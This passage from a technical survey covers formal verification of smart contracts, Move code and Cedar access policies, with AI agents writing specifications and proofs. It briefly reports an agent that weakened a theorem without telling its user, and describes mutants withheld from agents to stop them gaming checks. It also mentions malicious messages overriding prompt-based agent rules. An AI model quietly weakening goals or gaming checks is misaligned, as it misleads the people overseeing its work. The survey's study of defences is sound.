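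The transfer rule is just as easy to reuse, because it refers only to functions that every ERC-20 token has. The supply rule takes slightly more work, because its hook has to track the table of balances and the standard doesn't specify that table's name or storage location. Somebody has to adapt the hook to each token and check that it covers every place where balances change.

Logic specific to one contract may have no reusable specification. A lending platform, for example, has its own rules for interest, collateral and liquidation. By Dodds's criteria, tokens have a clean and widely accepted specification, but a new financial product may have no agreed specification beyond its own code.

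### Language models as judges

Bartoletti and colleagues tested whether a language model, GPT-5 (August 2025), could decide if a property holds just by reading the contract. They took five contracts of 28 to 303 lines on average, made altered versions with bugs or different behaviour, and described the properties in English. They then worked out by hand which properties held for each version. On 667 pairs of a property and a contract version, GPT-5 was right 92% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-4.

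The Certora Prover's language could express 494 of these tasks. The Prover was right on 77% of them and GPT-5 on 91%. False passes are the errors that matter most to a grader. Among the 238 tasks in which the property was false, the Prover wrongly passed 58 and GPT-5 wrongly passed 24.

The comparison is better evidence about small contracts than about large ones, since the three simplest examples supplied more than half of the tasks. Its results also depend on how well the researchers translated the properties into CVL, and some properties took several attempts. Even so, a model that reads the code can apparently detect behaviour that a prover's approximations hide, and newer models would probably do better.

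GPT-5 would still have a serious weakness as a grader. Over all 667 tasks, it judged 32 of the 341 false properties to be true, or about 9%, and it gave no proof that anyone could check. Comments in the submitted code might also mislead the model, while a prover ignores them.

GPT-5 was more useful for checking the rules themselves. Bartoletti and colleagues gave it properties from two of Certora's published audit reports, on the digital wallet Safe and the savings protocol infiniFi. In 12 cases, GPT-5 disagreed with the report because the formal rule didn't match its English description, such as when the rule used "at most" and the description used "less than". In six other cases, the auditors had run the Prover on an altered contract with a type of call disabled, without mentioning this in the report. GPT-5 also made mistakes, including missing three violations.

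A model's answer is much more trustworthy if someone can run it. Neuroforger, a tool built by Bartoletti and Lipparini, prompts GPT-5 for a counterexample in the form of a test program, then runs the program. If the property fails in that run, the counterexample is certain. On 109 tasks about the bank contract, Neuroforger found 48 of the 52 violations and raised no false alarms. When it finds no counterexample, it outputs "true?" because the model may have overlooked one.

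### EquiVM: proofs about bytecode

A grader needs a proof to be certain that no counterexample exists. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou built EquiVM, a framework in which AI agents prove in Lean that a contract's bytecode meets a readable specification. No end-to-end verified compiler exists for the EVM, so EquiVM needs a separate proof for each contract. Because each proof is about the bytecode itself, it holds regardless of which compiler produced that bytecode.

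EquiVM defines the EVM in Lean by extending an earlier model from the company Nethermind. The definition can run programs, and it passes all the official Ethereum conformance tests for the Cancun version of the EVM. Even so, the agents could not at first finish two of the proofs, because a bug in the definition made certain very long memory reads return nothing. They completed both after the researchers fixed the bug.

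The specifications are in a language called Stele, which looks like Solidity but uses whole numbers of unlimited size. A specification therefore has to say explicitly where a number may overflow. The theorem is a form of refinement:

For every starting state and every call, the bytecode either runs out of gas or has the same result as some run of the specification.

Gas is the fee that a caller pays for each instruction. The two runs have the "same result" if both succeed with the same returned data and the same final state of every account, or if both fail and undo their changes. When a specification calls another contract, Stele's definition runs that contract's actual bytecode, so the theorem covers callbacks like the one that changed B's credit in the bank. It also covers loops with any number of iterations.

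Agents completed such proofs for 35 real contracts with a total of 11,146 lines of source code. The researchers measured nine proofs in detail, including those for Safe, two large lending protocols and versions 3 and 4 of the exchange Uniswap. GPT-6 Astra needed six to 35 hours of active work for each, and it completed four of the nine from the initial prompt alone. The largest contract has 24,009 bytes of bytecode, close to the EVM's limit. Its specification is 1,884 lines long, and its proof is 145,336 lines long.

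Changing a contract doesn't mean starting again. The researchers measured the cost of repairing the proof for Safe:

| Task | Active time | Human prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original proof | 18 h 14 min | 2 |
| Each of four changes to the source | 39 min to 1 h 41 min | 1 |
| Stronger compiler optimization | 28 min | 1 |
| Different compilation method | 11 h 3 min | 14 |

The different compilation method rearranged so much of the bytecode that the repair was largely a new proof.

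Four of the nine theorems have extra conditions. Some exclude only cases that cannot occur in practice, such as a call with more gas than any block can supply. One is a real assumption, that five addresses stored in a vault contract have the proper length. In the runs for two lending contracts, the agent stopped and asked before adding a condition, whereas Paraskevopoulou's earlier agent had weakened a theorem without telling her.

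The trusted base consists mainly of the EVM definition, the refinement statement and Lean. It also includes Lean's compiler, because the proofs use a Lean feature that runs a compiled computation and accepts the result as an axiom. The comparator tool would reject these proofs if it permitted only Lean's three standard axioms.

### Specifications drafted from the source

EquiVM derives its specifications from the contracts themselves, not from a standard such as ERC-20. For Solidity contracts, a program translates the source into a draft in Stele. An agent then fills the gaps, compares the draft with the bytecode on random inputs, and changes the draft where the two disagree. The finished specification accurately describes what the contract does, which may not be what its users want.

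A specification drafted from the faulty transfer function would also read both balances before writing either. The refinement proof could then succeed, and the theorem would guarantee that Alice ends up with 140 tokens.

The process can still find errors introduced when the source is compiled to bytecode. While writing specifications for two contracts, agents found a known bug in the Solidity compiler that sometimes leaves old data behind when a contract replaces an array. Random tests had missed it. The researchers recompiled both contracts with a corrected compiler, so those two theorems do not cover the deployed bytecode. For five of the nine measured contracts, the proved bytecode matches a deployed contract, apart from values set at deployment and, in one case, a compiler-generated hash.

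Showing that a contract does what its users want requires proving a further property of its specification. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou did this for a simple ERC-20 token by proving in Lean that every successful call in the Stele specification preserves the supply rule. They then used refinement to carry the result over to the bytecode. The final theorem doesn't refer to Stele or refinement, so a reader who wants to know only whether the balances add up can ignore the specification that an agent drafted. The proof of the supply rule would fail for the faulty token.

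A grader could also reverse the process and write the Stele specification of a token first. Stele keeps the storage layout separate from the rest of the specification, so the same text can describe bytecode from different compilers. An AI system could then submit any bytecode with its layout and a proof that the bytecode refines the specification. The 35 proofs suggest that current models could write such proofs, but no agent in the experiments had to write a contract for a specification fixed in advance.

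Such a grader would need checks for the behaviour that EquiVM omits. The theorem doesn't cover calls that run out of gas. A contract that loops forever on every call always runs out, so it refines every specification. Testing that ordinary calls finish within a reasonable gas limit would catch such a contract. EquiVM also doesn't model events, so a token that never emits a Transfer event could pass the refinement check and satisfy both the transfer and supply rules, even though ERC-20 requires that event.

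## Move contracts: the Move Prover and the Aptos framework

Meta engineers developed Move, a smart contract language, for the company's discontinued blockchain Diem. Other blockchains, including Aptos, now use it. Its designers built the language together with a verifier, the Move Prover, which translates code and specification into formulas for an SMT solver. *Fast and Reliable Formal Verification of Smart Contracts with the Move Prover* (Dill, Grieskamp and colleagues, 2021) reports that the prover could check all of Diem's Move code, about 8,800 lines, in a few minutes. Solidity, by contrast, has quirks that can make verification hard in practice, according to *Formal verification in Solidity and Move* (Bartoletti, Crafa and Lipparini, 2025).

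### What Move rules out in advance

A reference gives a program access to data stored elsewhere. Suppose a function receives two references, r and s, writes 5 through r and then reads through s. In C, r and s may point to the same number or to different ones, so a verifier has to consider both cases, and the number of cases grows quickly with the number of references. Move follows Rust's rule that a piece of data can have either one reference that may change it or any number that may only read it, so if r can write, s must point to something else.

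Move keeps permanent data in global storage, which works like a table with one entry for each type and address. For example, `Balance[a]` is the balance record at address `a`. Two accesses can involve the same data only if they use the same type and address. Specifications can refer to these entries directly.

A run-time error, such as an overflow, a missing record or a failed assertion, aborts the whole transaction and undoes all its changes except the fee charged. A function's contract therefore has to specify when the function aborts, but doesn't have to describe the state after a partial run.

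These rules let the prover replace references with plain values. Take a function that adds 1 to a number through a reference:

```
before:  fun increment(x: &mut u64) { *x = *x + 1 }
         increment(&mut s.f)

after:   fun increment(x: u64): u64 { x + 1 }
         s.f = increment(s.f)
```

The second version works on a copy and writes the result back. No other code can read `s.f` while the reference exists, so the two versions have the same effect. If a reference may point to either of two variables, the prover records which one it points to and writes the value back there. The solver then only has to determine whether two addresses in global storage are equal, and needs no model of memory in which any two references might overlap.

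### A function contract for powers

Grieskamp, Zhang and Kashyap (2026), in *Hybrid Mechanical and Agentic Specification Inference*, use a function that computes a power by repeated multiplication. Slightly simplified, the function and its specification are:

```
fun pow(base: u64, exp: u64): u64 {
  let (r, i) = (1, 0);
  while (i < exp) {
    r = r * base;
    i = i + 1;
  } spec {
    invariant i <= exp && r == math_pow(base, i);
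  };
  r
}

spec pow {
  ensures   result == math_pow(base, exp);
  aborts_if math_pow(base, exp) > MAX_U64;
}
```

The helper `math_pow` exists only in the specification, where whole numbers have no upper limit. The program's numbers cannot exceed 2^64 − 1, or about 1.8 · 10^19. So `pow(10, 19)` returns 10^19, and `pow(10, 20)` aborts.

The invariant holds at the start, when i = 0 and r = 1. Each iteration multiplies r by the base and adds 1 to i, which preserves the invariant. When the loop ends, i equals exp, so r is the required power.

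For a function with `aborts_if` clauses, the prover shows that the function aborts whenever one of the conditions holds and never aborts otherwise. This excludes a function that always fails, which the transfer and supply rules for Ethereum tokens would accept. However, developers can leave the abort conditions unspecified, and then the prover doesn't check when the function aborts.

`pow` doesn't change global storage, so it needs no `modifies` clause. A function that transfers tokens does:

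| Clause | Function contract for a transfer |
|---|---|
| `modifies` | The balance records at `from` and `to` |
| `aborts_if` | A record is missing, `from` has less than `amount`, or the addresses differ and the new balance at `to` would be too large |
| `ensures` | If the addresses differ, `from` loses `amount` and `to` gains it; if they are equal, the balance stays the same |

The separate case for equal addresses is the one that the faulty iToken contract got wrong.

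Each clause in a Move specification is simple, but a full specification can still be long. Diem's specifications were 6,500 lines, about three-quarters the length of the code, and Dill and colleagues considered them more verbose than necessary.

### Specifications in the Aptos framework

The Aptos framework is the collection of smart contracts that provides the blockchain's basic functions. Its developers ship it with specifications, and Park, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Aptos Framework with Formal Verification*, ran the prover on all three packages:

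| Package | Contents | Verification conditions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| move-stdlib | Basic Move library | 138 | 2.1 s |
| aptos-stdlib | Aptos's own library | 338 | 18.7 s |
| aptos-framework | Coins, staking, voting and other operations | 525 | 85.6 s |

Each verification condition covers one function, or one version of it for a particular type, with all its clauses.

The developers and their auditors also listed security requirements for more than 40 modules and proved most of them. For example, only minting and burning may change a coin's supply, so the specification attaches the condition "supply unchanged" to every other function in the coin module. The proofs hold for every type of coin, so nobody has to adapt the rule to each one.

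A more demanding requirement is that `block_prologue`, which runs at the start of every block, never aborts. If it did, the network would stop producing blocks. Park and colleagues proved this requirement, although a run can involve 96 functions in 22 modules. In the process, they found and fixed possible overflows, including one in the calculation of staking rewards. The proof assumes certain conditions about the virtual machine that calls the function, and people checked those by hand.

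Some of the other proofs are weaker than the word "verified" suggests. For several mathematical functions on 128-bit numbers, the team checked only an 8-bit version. They also checked some complex loops for only a limited number of iterations.

The prover runs in Aptos's automated tests, so a code change that violates a specification fails the tests. The developers also generate the reference documentation from the specifications. But the tests don't ensure that new code has specifications. In 2026, Grieskamp, Zhang and Kashyap selected 24 framework functions that had no specifications, ten of them from experimental trading modules. A current figure for how much of the framework has specifications is hard to find. The specification language is still changing, according to Aptos's *Move Specification Language*.

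### One specification for many pricing functions

Some Move specifications can grade code that nobody has written yet. Grieskamp, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Verification of Imperative First-Class Functions in Move*, describe an exchange that holds reserves of two tokens and stores its pricing function as data. Whoever creates an exchange can supply a different function, but it has to meet four conditions:

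- It never aborts.
- It never pays out more than the reserve.
- A larger payment never buys less.
- The product of the two reserves never falls.

Suppose the exchange holds 1,000 of each token and a trader pays in 100. The simplest pricing function pays out 1,000 · 100 / 1,100, rounded down to 90. The reserves become 1,100 and 910, and their product rises from 1,000,000 to 1,001,000.

The prover accepted this function without help. It rejected a version that read its fee from global storage, because that version could abort. Adding checks and a default fee fixed this, though the proof then needed a short hint. The researchers expect harder pricing functions to need more substantial hints or unproved assumptions. The code that uses the pricing function needs only one proof, which relies on the four conditions.

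### Deriving function contracts from code

Park and colleagues wrote many of the detailed specifications by reading each function's code and comments. Weakest-precondition analysis can do much of this work mechanically. It starts at the end of a function and works backwards, replacing each variable with the expression assigned to it. Suppose a function adds 1 to x and then doubles it. Working backwards, the doubling gives 2x, and replacing x with x + 1 gives 2(x + 1). The analysis derives that the function returns 2(x + 1) and aborts if this value is too large.

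The analysis cannot work through a loop with an unknown number of iterations unless someone supplies an invariant. In the inference study by Grieskamp and colleagues at Aptos Labs, an AI agent supplies it. For `pow`, the tool showed the agent the variables in the first few iterations, and the agent wrote the invariant. The tool then derived a correct abort condition, which holds when the multiplication overflows in some iteration, but the solver timed out on this condition after unfolding the definition of `math_pow` more than 55,000 times. The agent proved that the last product is the largest, which reduced the condition to a single comparison.

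The study used 26 functions, 13 of which had loops that needed an invariant. Two models, Sol 5.6 and the cheaper Terra 5.6, each made four attempts per function in three set-ups: without the analysis, with instructions to start with it, and with the choice left to the agent.

| | Agent alone | Analysis first | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 5.6: complete runs out of 104 | 103 | 98 | 98 |
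| Sol 5.6: cost per run | $0.353 | $0.304 | $0.306 |
| Terra 5.6: complete runs out of 104 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Terra 5.6: cost per run | $0.202 | $0.161 | $0.181 |

Without the analysis, the agents completed 99% and 93% of their runs. The analysis made no significant difference to completeness but cut the average cost by 11–21%. This overall saving is uncertain, as only one of the four comparisons clearly showed a saving. The saving is much clearer for functions without such loops, where the analysis derived the whole contract and costs fell by 40–64%. For the other functions, costs rose by 9–22% because the agent still had to find the invariant and also read the tool's long output.

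### Withheld mutants

A function can satisfy a weak contract and still be wrong. Equilibrium, a company that built a testing tool for Move specifications, gives the example of a function that divides x by y, whose specification requires only that it abort when y is 0. If the function computes the remainder instead, it returns 1 rather than 3 for 7 and 2, but the prover still accepts it. Adding the condition that the result equals x / y makes the proof fail.

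A mutant is an altered version of a program, and a specification kills it if the prover finds a violation. A surviving mutant is a wrong program that the specification would accept. CertiK's *The Move Prover* reports finding a weak specification this way, and Certora uses mutants to assess its own rules.

Grieskamp and colleagues made six mutants of each function and confirmed that a handwritten specification killed all six. A mutant that survived an agent's contract therefore indicates a missing requirement rather than a harmless change. A run counted as complete only if its function contract killed all six mutants. The researchers hid the mutants from the agents, who could otherwise have added conditions aimed only at those six errors.

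All 624 runs passed the ordinary checks, which included a successful proof and a search for tricks such as invented preconditions. Only the mutants exposed the incomplete function contracts. For example, in every failed run on a function that partitions a list in place, the surviving mutant overwrote an element instead of swapping it with another. The function contract did not require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, an omission that also makes a sorting specification inadequate.

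Eleven other failures involved two functions that can leave a loop early, and occurred only in runs with access to the analysis. The agent accepted the derived function contract once the proof succeeded, although the contract did not cover an error on the early exit.

Six mutants test only six requirements, so a function contract that kills them all may still be incomplete. The same researchers built the analysis and wrote the mutants and the reference specifications.

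### An earlier generator

*Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (Fu, Xu and Kim, 2025) tests a tool called MSG on 357 functions from the Aptos libraries, using an older model, o3-mini. MSG has separate agents for abort conditions, modified storage, results and loop invariants. For 300 of the functions (84%), at least one of three attempts produced a specification that the prover accepted. A single agent that wrote the whole specification at once succeeded on 191 functions, and MSG without feedback from the prover succeeded on 253.

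MSG's specifications implied 82% of the clauses that experts had written for the functions it completed. They also contained 291 clauses that had no counterpart among the experts' clauses. The clauses MSG missed were mostly abort conditions in functions with deeply nested calls.

Fu and colleagues also tested the specifications by deleting random parts of the code and running the prover again. This rarely exposed a gap, which they take as evidence that the specifications were comprehensive. But they used the test only for clauses about results, so it provides little evidence about the missing abort conditions. The experts' specifications were public, so the model's training data may have included some of them. Grieskamp, Zhang and Kashyap reduced this risk by choosing functions that had no expert specifications.

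### Can a derived function contract grade code?

A function contract derived from a program repeats the program's mistakes, as EquiVM's drafted specifications do. If someone wrote the faulty iToken transfer in Move, the analysis would at least put transfers from an account to itself in a separate clause, where a reader might notice the error.

A derived function contract is more useful for grading later versions. A programmer might speed up `pow` by repeatedly squaring the base:

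```
while (exp > 0) {
  if (exp % 2 == 1) { r = r * base };
  base = base * base;
  exp = exp / 2;
}
```

For a base of 2^32 and an exponent of 1, the original returns 2^32. The new version computes the same result but then squares the base once more and aborts because 2^64 is too large. The old function contract rejects this version. Mutants are small faulty changes like this one, so the study is direct evidence that derived function contracts can catch them. The study did not test whether agents could prove correct rewrites, which may need new loop invariants.

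If the original has a bug, its function contract will also reject the corrected version. Someone then has to decide which behaviour is right.

Derived function contracts can also help prove a requirement that a person has specified, such as the supply rule for tokens. In that proof, the prover can use the contract of `transfer` without examining the function's code again. An agent can therefore write the contracts of the supporting functions, as CryptoProver's agent did, while people write the main requirements.

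Those requirements have to come from knowledge of what the code is for. One function in the Aptos framework accepted a caller at any of ten reserved addresses. It could create a record at the caller's address and then look for it at address 0x1, so it would abort if the caller was at a different address. A derived function contract would have included this as one more abort condition. Park and colleagues found the error because they had specified that the function should accept only the caller at 0x1, and the code failed the proof.

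## Access-control policies: Cedar and AWS Zelkova

The requirement that only the caller at 0x1 may use an Aptos function is an access-control rule. Cloud services often keep such rules outside the program, in an access-control policy. When a user tries to read a file or delete a record, the application sends a request to a policy engine, which allows or denies it. The policy is the code to be graded, and it is easier to grade than most code because it usually has no loops and has only two possible outputs.

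A request consists of a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and some context, such as the time or network address. The meaning of a policy P is the set of requests it allows:

allowed(P) = all requests r such that P allows r.

Two policies are equivalent if they allow the same set of requests, even if their text differs. Policy P is no more permissive than policy Q if Q allows every request that P allows, or allowed(P) ⊆ allowed(Q). Testing compares two policies on only some requests, while an SMT solver can compare them on every possible request.

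### Zelkova's comparisons

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) write policies to control who can use their files, servers and other resources. Each policy is a list of statements that allow or deny access. A request succeeds only if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. Zelkova, a tool that AWS built to analyse these policies, translates each one into a formula of the form

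(A1 or A2 or ...) and not (D1 or D2 or ...),

where each A is an allow statement and each D a deny statement.

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al.) gives the example of a folder for a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. To check whether X is no more permissive than Y, Zelkova uses a solver to search for a request that X allows and Y denies. No such request exists, so X is no more permissive than Y. But Y allows many requests that X denies, such as a stranger reading the answers, because Y withholds the answers only from students.

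Users write the property they want to check as a second policy, which sets an upper or lower bound on what the original policy may allow. They don't have to learn a separate specification language.

Most of the difficulty comes from text patterns. The pattern ab\*bc matches any text that starts with "ab" and ends with "bc", except "abc", where the two parts overlap, so Zelkova has to exclude that case explicitly. Patterns make the problem PSPACE-complete, so some questions could take impractically long, but Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds.

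Some checks need no input from the customer. The best known checks that a policy does not grant public access. In *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain that AWS wanted customers to be able to turn this check on with one click. Zelkova therefore treats the accounts, networks and users named in the policy as trusted. If anyone else has access, the policy is public. D'Antoni and colleagues add that a policy also counts as public if it admits more than a certain number of internet addresses. The check suits nearly every customer, but it would accept a policy that names the wrong account.

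AWS services were already calling Zelkova many millions of times a day in 2018, and the volume later reached a billion solver queries a day. If the solvers time out, the service treats the policy as public, which is safe but can lock out legitimate users.

### Cedar and its Lean model

AWS designed a newer policy language, Cedar, with this kind of analysis in mind. Developers can use Cedar for the access rules of their own applications. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, use an application for to-do lists as their example. Two of its rules are:

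```
permit(principal, action, resource)
when { resource is List && resource.owner == principal };

forbid(principal in Team::"interns",
       action == Action::"CreateList",
       resource == Application::"TinyTodo");
```

The first rule lets users do anything with lists they own, and the second stops interns from creating lists. A matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule, and Cedar denies any request that no `permit` rule matches.

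A schema declares the application's types, attributes and actions, for example that every list has an owner who is a user. Cedar's validator checks the policy against the schema and rejects any rule that refers to an undeclared attribute. Validation matters for security because the policy engine ignores any rule that causes an error. If a `forbid` rule contains a misspelled attribute and nobody validates it, the engine could allow the requests that the rule should block.

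Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a formal specification of the language. It is an executable model in Lean with 1,673 lines, accompanied by 5,714 lines of proofs. The team proved, among other things, that:

- A matching `forbid` rule always leads to a denial.
- Cedar never allows a request without a matching `permit` rule.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
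- A policy that passes validation never causes a type error.
- Every evaluation terminates.

These theorems hold for every policy that anyone writes in Cedar, much as CompCert's theorem holds for every C program it compiles.

However, the engine that applications run is 15,693 lines of Rust, and no proof connects it to the model. The Cedar team judged in 2024 that verification tools for Rust couldn't yet handle such code, though CryptoProver's results may have made that judgement out of date. Instead, the team generates millions of random policies and requests every day and checks whether the model and the Rust code give the same answers. They also test properties of the Rust code directly, such as whether printing a policy and parsing it again gives back the same policy.

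The proofs exposed four bugs, and testing exposed 21. In one of the 21, the model and the Rust code measured the length of a string differently. The text "é", for example, is one character but usually two bytes. The team decided that the string-length feature confused users and dropped it.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed. In one, the Rust code incorrectly implemented the `in` operator, which rules use to check whether someone belongs to a team. Such a bug can produce wrong access decisions. The researchers noticed that 35.5% of the conditions in a typical test run were just "true" or "false", and wrote a better generator. The comparison is good evidence that the engine follows the model, but it is weaker than a refinement proof.

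### Restrictions that make the analysis decidable

Cedar's symbolic compiler translates policies into formulas for a solver. Suppose a developer starts with one rule that lets every user create lists and view their own, and another that forbids interns from creating lists. The developer then merges them into one `permit` rule that excludes interns. The solver finds a request that only the old version allows, in which an intern asks to view his own lists.

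The compiler's encoding is sound and complete, so two policies are equivalent whenever the solver reports that they are, and any difference it reports occurs on a real request. Cedar can guarantee both because it leaves out features that most programming languages have. The Certora Prover, by contrast, can raise false alarms and pass faulty contracts.

Cedar has no general loops, so every rule becomes a finite formula. The schema fixes the type of every expression, so the compiler can translate each type into one that the solver supports. Rules cannot change data.

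Cedar doesn't allow circular group membership, so a rule that applies only if team A is in team B and team B is in team A can never apply. A solver without this constraint would allow two teams to contain each other and report a false difference between policies with and without the rule. Adding the condition "no team contains itself" for all possible teams would prevent this error, but formulas about all teams would make the problem undecidable.

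Cutler and colleagues noticed that a rule can refer to only finitely many users, teams and resources. The compiler therefore states the conditions only for those, which in this example are A and B. One condition is that if B contains A, everything that contains B also contains A. If A also contained B, A would then contain itself, which the other condition forbids. The researchers proved on paper that these limited conditions suffice, and in 2024 they were still working on the Lean proof. Translating and solving their example policies took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

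### A floor and a ceiling for an album

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns English requirements into a formal specification and then into a Cedar policy. In its example, a musician shares a new album through a web application. Band members and the producer may download any track, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream a track once it is released. Every other request is denied.

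AutoCedar first builds a target out of floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a set outside which it must allow nothing. For a given action, let F contain every request in at least one floor, and let C contain the requests that lie within all the ceilings. Counting only requests for that action, a policy P passes if

F ⊆ allowed(P) ⊆ C.

Downloads have two floors, one for members of the album's band and one for the producer, and both exclude tracks under embargo. The requirements deny everything else, so the ceiling contains the same requests as the floors, and each download request has only one correct decision. Without the requirement to deny everything else, the ceiling would exclude only tracks under embargo. A policy could then allow or deny a journalist's request to download a track that isn't under embargo.

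The first policy that the language model wrote passed every check. To show what a failure looks like, the researchers deleted its rule about embargoes:

| Download request | Target | Faulty policy |
|---|---|---|
| Band member, no embargo | Must allow | Allows |
| Producer outside the band, no embargo | Must allow | Allows |
| Producer outside the band, embargo | Must deny | Allows |
| Fan outside the band, no embargo | Must deny | Denies |

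The solver returned the request in the third row. AutoCedar sends such a request back to the language model, along with the failed ceiling and an instruction to tighten the policy. If a floor fails, AutoCedar instructs the model to loosen the policy instead.

The specification here is almost the program, since, as Vatsa and colleagues point out, the floors AutoCedar derives already form a passing policy when joined. A model has to search for a policy only when the target comes from elsewhere and requires access that no floor contains. Most of the difficulty is therefore in getting the target right.

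The target also covers only the actions that the requirements mention. If the application had an action for deleting tracks, a policy that let everyone delete them would pass. A grader could prevent this by adding an empty ceiling for every other action in the schema.

### A schema error that no later check can detect

Suppose the schema gives each user a role, such as "band member". The rule for downloads would then be:

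```
principal.role == "band member"
```

A drummer in a different band has the same role and could download the album. The floors, the ceiling and the policy would all use this condition, so every check would pass. The solver couldn't return the drummer's request as a counterexample, because the schema doesn't record which band a user belongs to. When the researchers ran AutoCedar on the example, the model avoided this mistake by linking each track to its album, each album to its band and each band to its members.

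But the same run gave users an `isProducer` attribute that isn't tied to any album, so the producer of a different album could download these tracks. A language model acting as reviewer approved this. Vatsa and colleagues show how a later reviewer could correct it by recording each album's producer in the schema.

Checking whether a policy meets its target relies on Cedar's semantics, which AWS had to define only once for all users. The target itself has to match what the organization wants, so someone in each organization has to state that, review the result, and do both again whenever the rules change. By Dodds's criteria, Cedar has a clean, stable specification, but an organization's access rules may be neither written down nor stable.

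AWS reduces what customers have to specify in two ways. The public-access check enforces a rule that nearly everyone wants. IAM Access Analyzer uses Zelkova to list who outside a customer's account has access to its resources, and the customer decides whether each case is intended. Reviewing these cases is easier than writing a specification, but it still requires someone who knows who should have access.

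### How often AutoCedar gets the target right

CedarBench, a benchmark by the same team, has 221 tasks that each come with a schema and a target. AutoCedar solved all of them, whether it used GPT-5.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. It could make up to 20 attempts per task but needed fewer than three on average. GPT-5.5 solved 84 of a 100-task subset when it saw the target but had only one attempt and no feedback.

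Those results show that models can meet a given target. To test whether AutoCedar's own targets are right, the team compared its policies with 200 independently produced "gold" policies. They also took 316 requests from requirements documents for course registration, conference management and healthcare. For comparison, the same model, GPT-6-Luna, wrote policies directly from the requirements:

| Test | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
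|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to the gold policy | 178 of 200 | 132 of 200 |
| Requests that the generated schema can express | 270 of 316 | 253 of 316 |
| Expressible requests decided correctly | 268 of 270 | 109 of 253 |

Three of AutoCedar's 200 runs did not finish. Another 19 produced policies that passed every check against their own targets but were still wrong, which is about one in ten verified policies. In 17 of the 19, a floor required access that the gold policy denies, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Both methods received the correct schema, so the test did not measure the effect of schema errors. A language model wrote the requirements from structured descriptions, which probably made them clearer than real ones.

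Direct generation did worst on the healthcare requests, deciding only 51 of 189 correctly, because its schema was too general to express important distinctions. It decided 58 of the 64 requests in the other two sets correctly. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with people reviewing the targets.

### RAISE: learning from the solver's counterexamples

AutoCedar needs a target, a solver and often several attempts for every policy. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) instead trained small models to write a correct policy in one attempt. They used AutoCedar to build 5,800 scenarios, each with a schema, a target and a verified policy. The models first learned to imitate the verified policies. Then a model wrote eight policies for each requirement, and the solver checked them.

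A reward for passing teaches the model only when the eight policies earn different rewards. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing, which happened in more than a third of the smaller model's groups. RAISE then picks the checks that failed most often and creates a separate prompt for each, including a counterexample if the solver found one. The model tries again, and policies that pass the whole target earn a reward. The update trains the model to write such policies from the original prompt, so it doesn't need the hints later.

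| Model, one attempt at each of 375 test scenarios | Correct policies |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 2.67% |
| After imitation | 42.93% |
| After imitation and pass-or-fail rewards | 43.47% |
| After imitation and RAISE's hints | 46.93% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.67% |

Most of the gain came from imitation. The hints added four percentage points, or 15 scenarios, in a single training run. The comparison with the two larger models probably favors the small model, because AutoCedar produced both the training targets and the test targets, so the small model could learn how AutoCedar interprets ambiguous requirements. On CedarBench, whose targets did not come from AutoCedar, the hints raised the small model's score from 39.37% to 43.44%, but the larger models were not tested there.

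Counterexamples helped more when the model could see them while repairing a policy. After imitation training, one repair attempt with the failed checks and counterexamples raised the score from 42.93% to 64.00%. Telling the model only that it had failed added two percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated one organization with a fixed schema and changing rules. The small model solved 20 of 256 new cases before training on that organization's data, and 243 after training on 1,024 of its cases. A model can apparently learn one organization's conventions well, but only after someone supplies many examples with correct targets.

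### Cedar policies for AI agents

AI agents that use tools also need access rules. Developers often put these rules in the agent's prompt, where a malicious message may override them. A policy engine outside the model can check each tool call before it runs. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) turns an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar rules. A program derives the schema from the tool descriptions, and a language model writes the rules. Cedar's tools check the rules for invalid syntax, schema violations and contradictions, and another language model judges whether they match the instructions.

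The researchers tested the Cedar policy on recorded runs of agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had written an 88-rule policy for these agents and implemented 23 of the rules by hand. Even when those 23 rules were in force, the Cedar policy blocked 42 of 49 runs with adversarial prompts. The other seven contained no attempt to change a record.

However, it also blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to change a record. Some of these blocks may be correct, since one rule requires confirmation before every change. But Mondl and colleagues measured how much the policy enforced, not whether agents could still do their work. A policy that forbade every change would have scored at least as well on the runs in which the agent attempted one. Testing the policy against a list of changes it must allow would expose rules that are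 too strict.

Cedar's restrictions also matter more for agents, because a rule such as "check for allergies before prescribing a drug" depends on what the agent did earlier, and the engine stores nothing between requests. The application has to record the agent's steps and supply them with each request. If it records an allergy check that never took place, even a correct policy will allow the prescription.

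## The Rust standard library and function contracts for shared interfaces

A programming language's standard library is easier to specify than an organization's access rules, which may be unwritten and may change often. The library's documentation describes what each function does, and its maintainers rarely change that behaviour because existing programs depend on it. The library supplies common operations, such as sorting and searching, to every program in the language. One function contract can therefore serve every program that calls the function, and graders can use it to check every new version of the function's code.

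### A function contract for binary search

Rust's `binary_search` looks for a value x in a slice, which is a row of elements stored next to each other. The function halves the search range at each step, so it needs a sorted slice. If the slice s has n elements, the function contract is:

```
requires  s[j] <= s[k] whenever j <= k
ensures   if the result is Ok(i):   i < n and s[i] == x
          if the result is Err(i):  i <= n,
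                                    s[j] < x for every j < i,
                                    s[j] > x for every j >= i
```

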